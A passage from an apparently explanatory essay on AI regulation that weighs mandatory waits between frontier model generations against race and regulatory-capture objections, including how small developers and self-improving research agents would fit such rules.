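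The objection is weaker against a wait than against a pause. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese rival, and a 75-day wait in each generation delays its progress by only 30 days because its older models keep working. Its lead would last about six generations. If each wait delayed progress by the full 75 days, the lead would disappear after little more than two. A government could use that time to negotiate, although a rival that expects to catch up has less reason to agree to anything.

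The other main objection is that the companies asking for these rules would benefit from them. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because Amodei has a large financial interest in how the government regulates Anthropic's rivals.

The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A rule that delays only models much stronger than existing ones would mostly delay the leader and give smaller competitors time to catch up. The fixed costs of assessments and audits are a more serious barrier to new companies. Legislators could lower that barrier by exempting small developers, as California does from many of its requirements with a $500 million revenue threshold.

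However, exempting small companies would leave a gap. Weco AI, which is tiny compared with Anthropic, improved its research agent without training a new model. If a small developer could one day run a closed self-improvement loop on rented chips with someone else's model, the rules would have to be based on computing power and models rather than company size.
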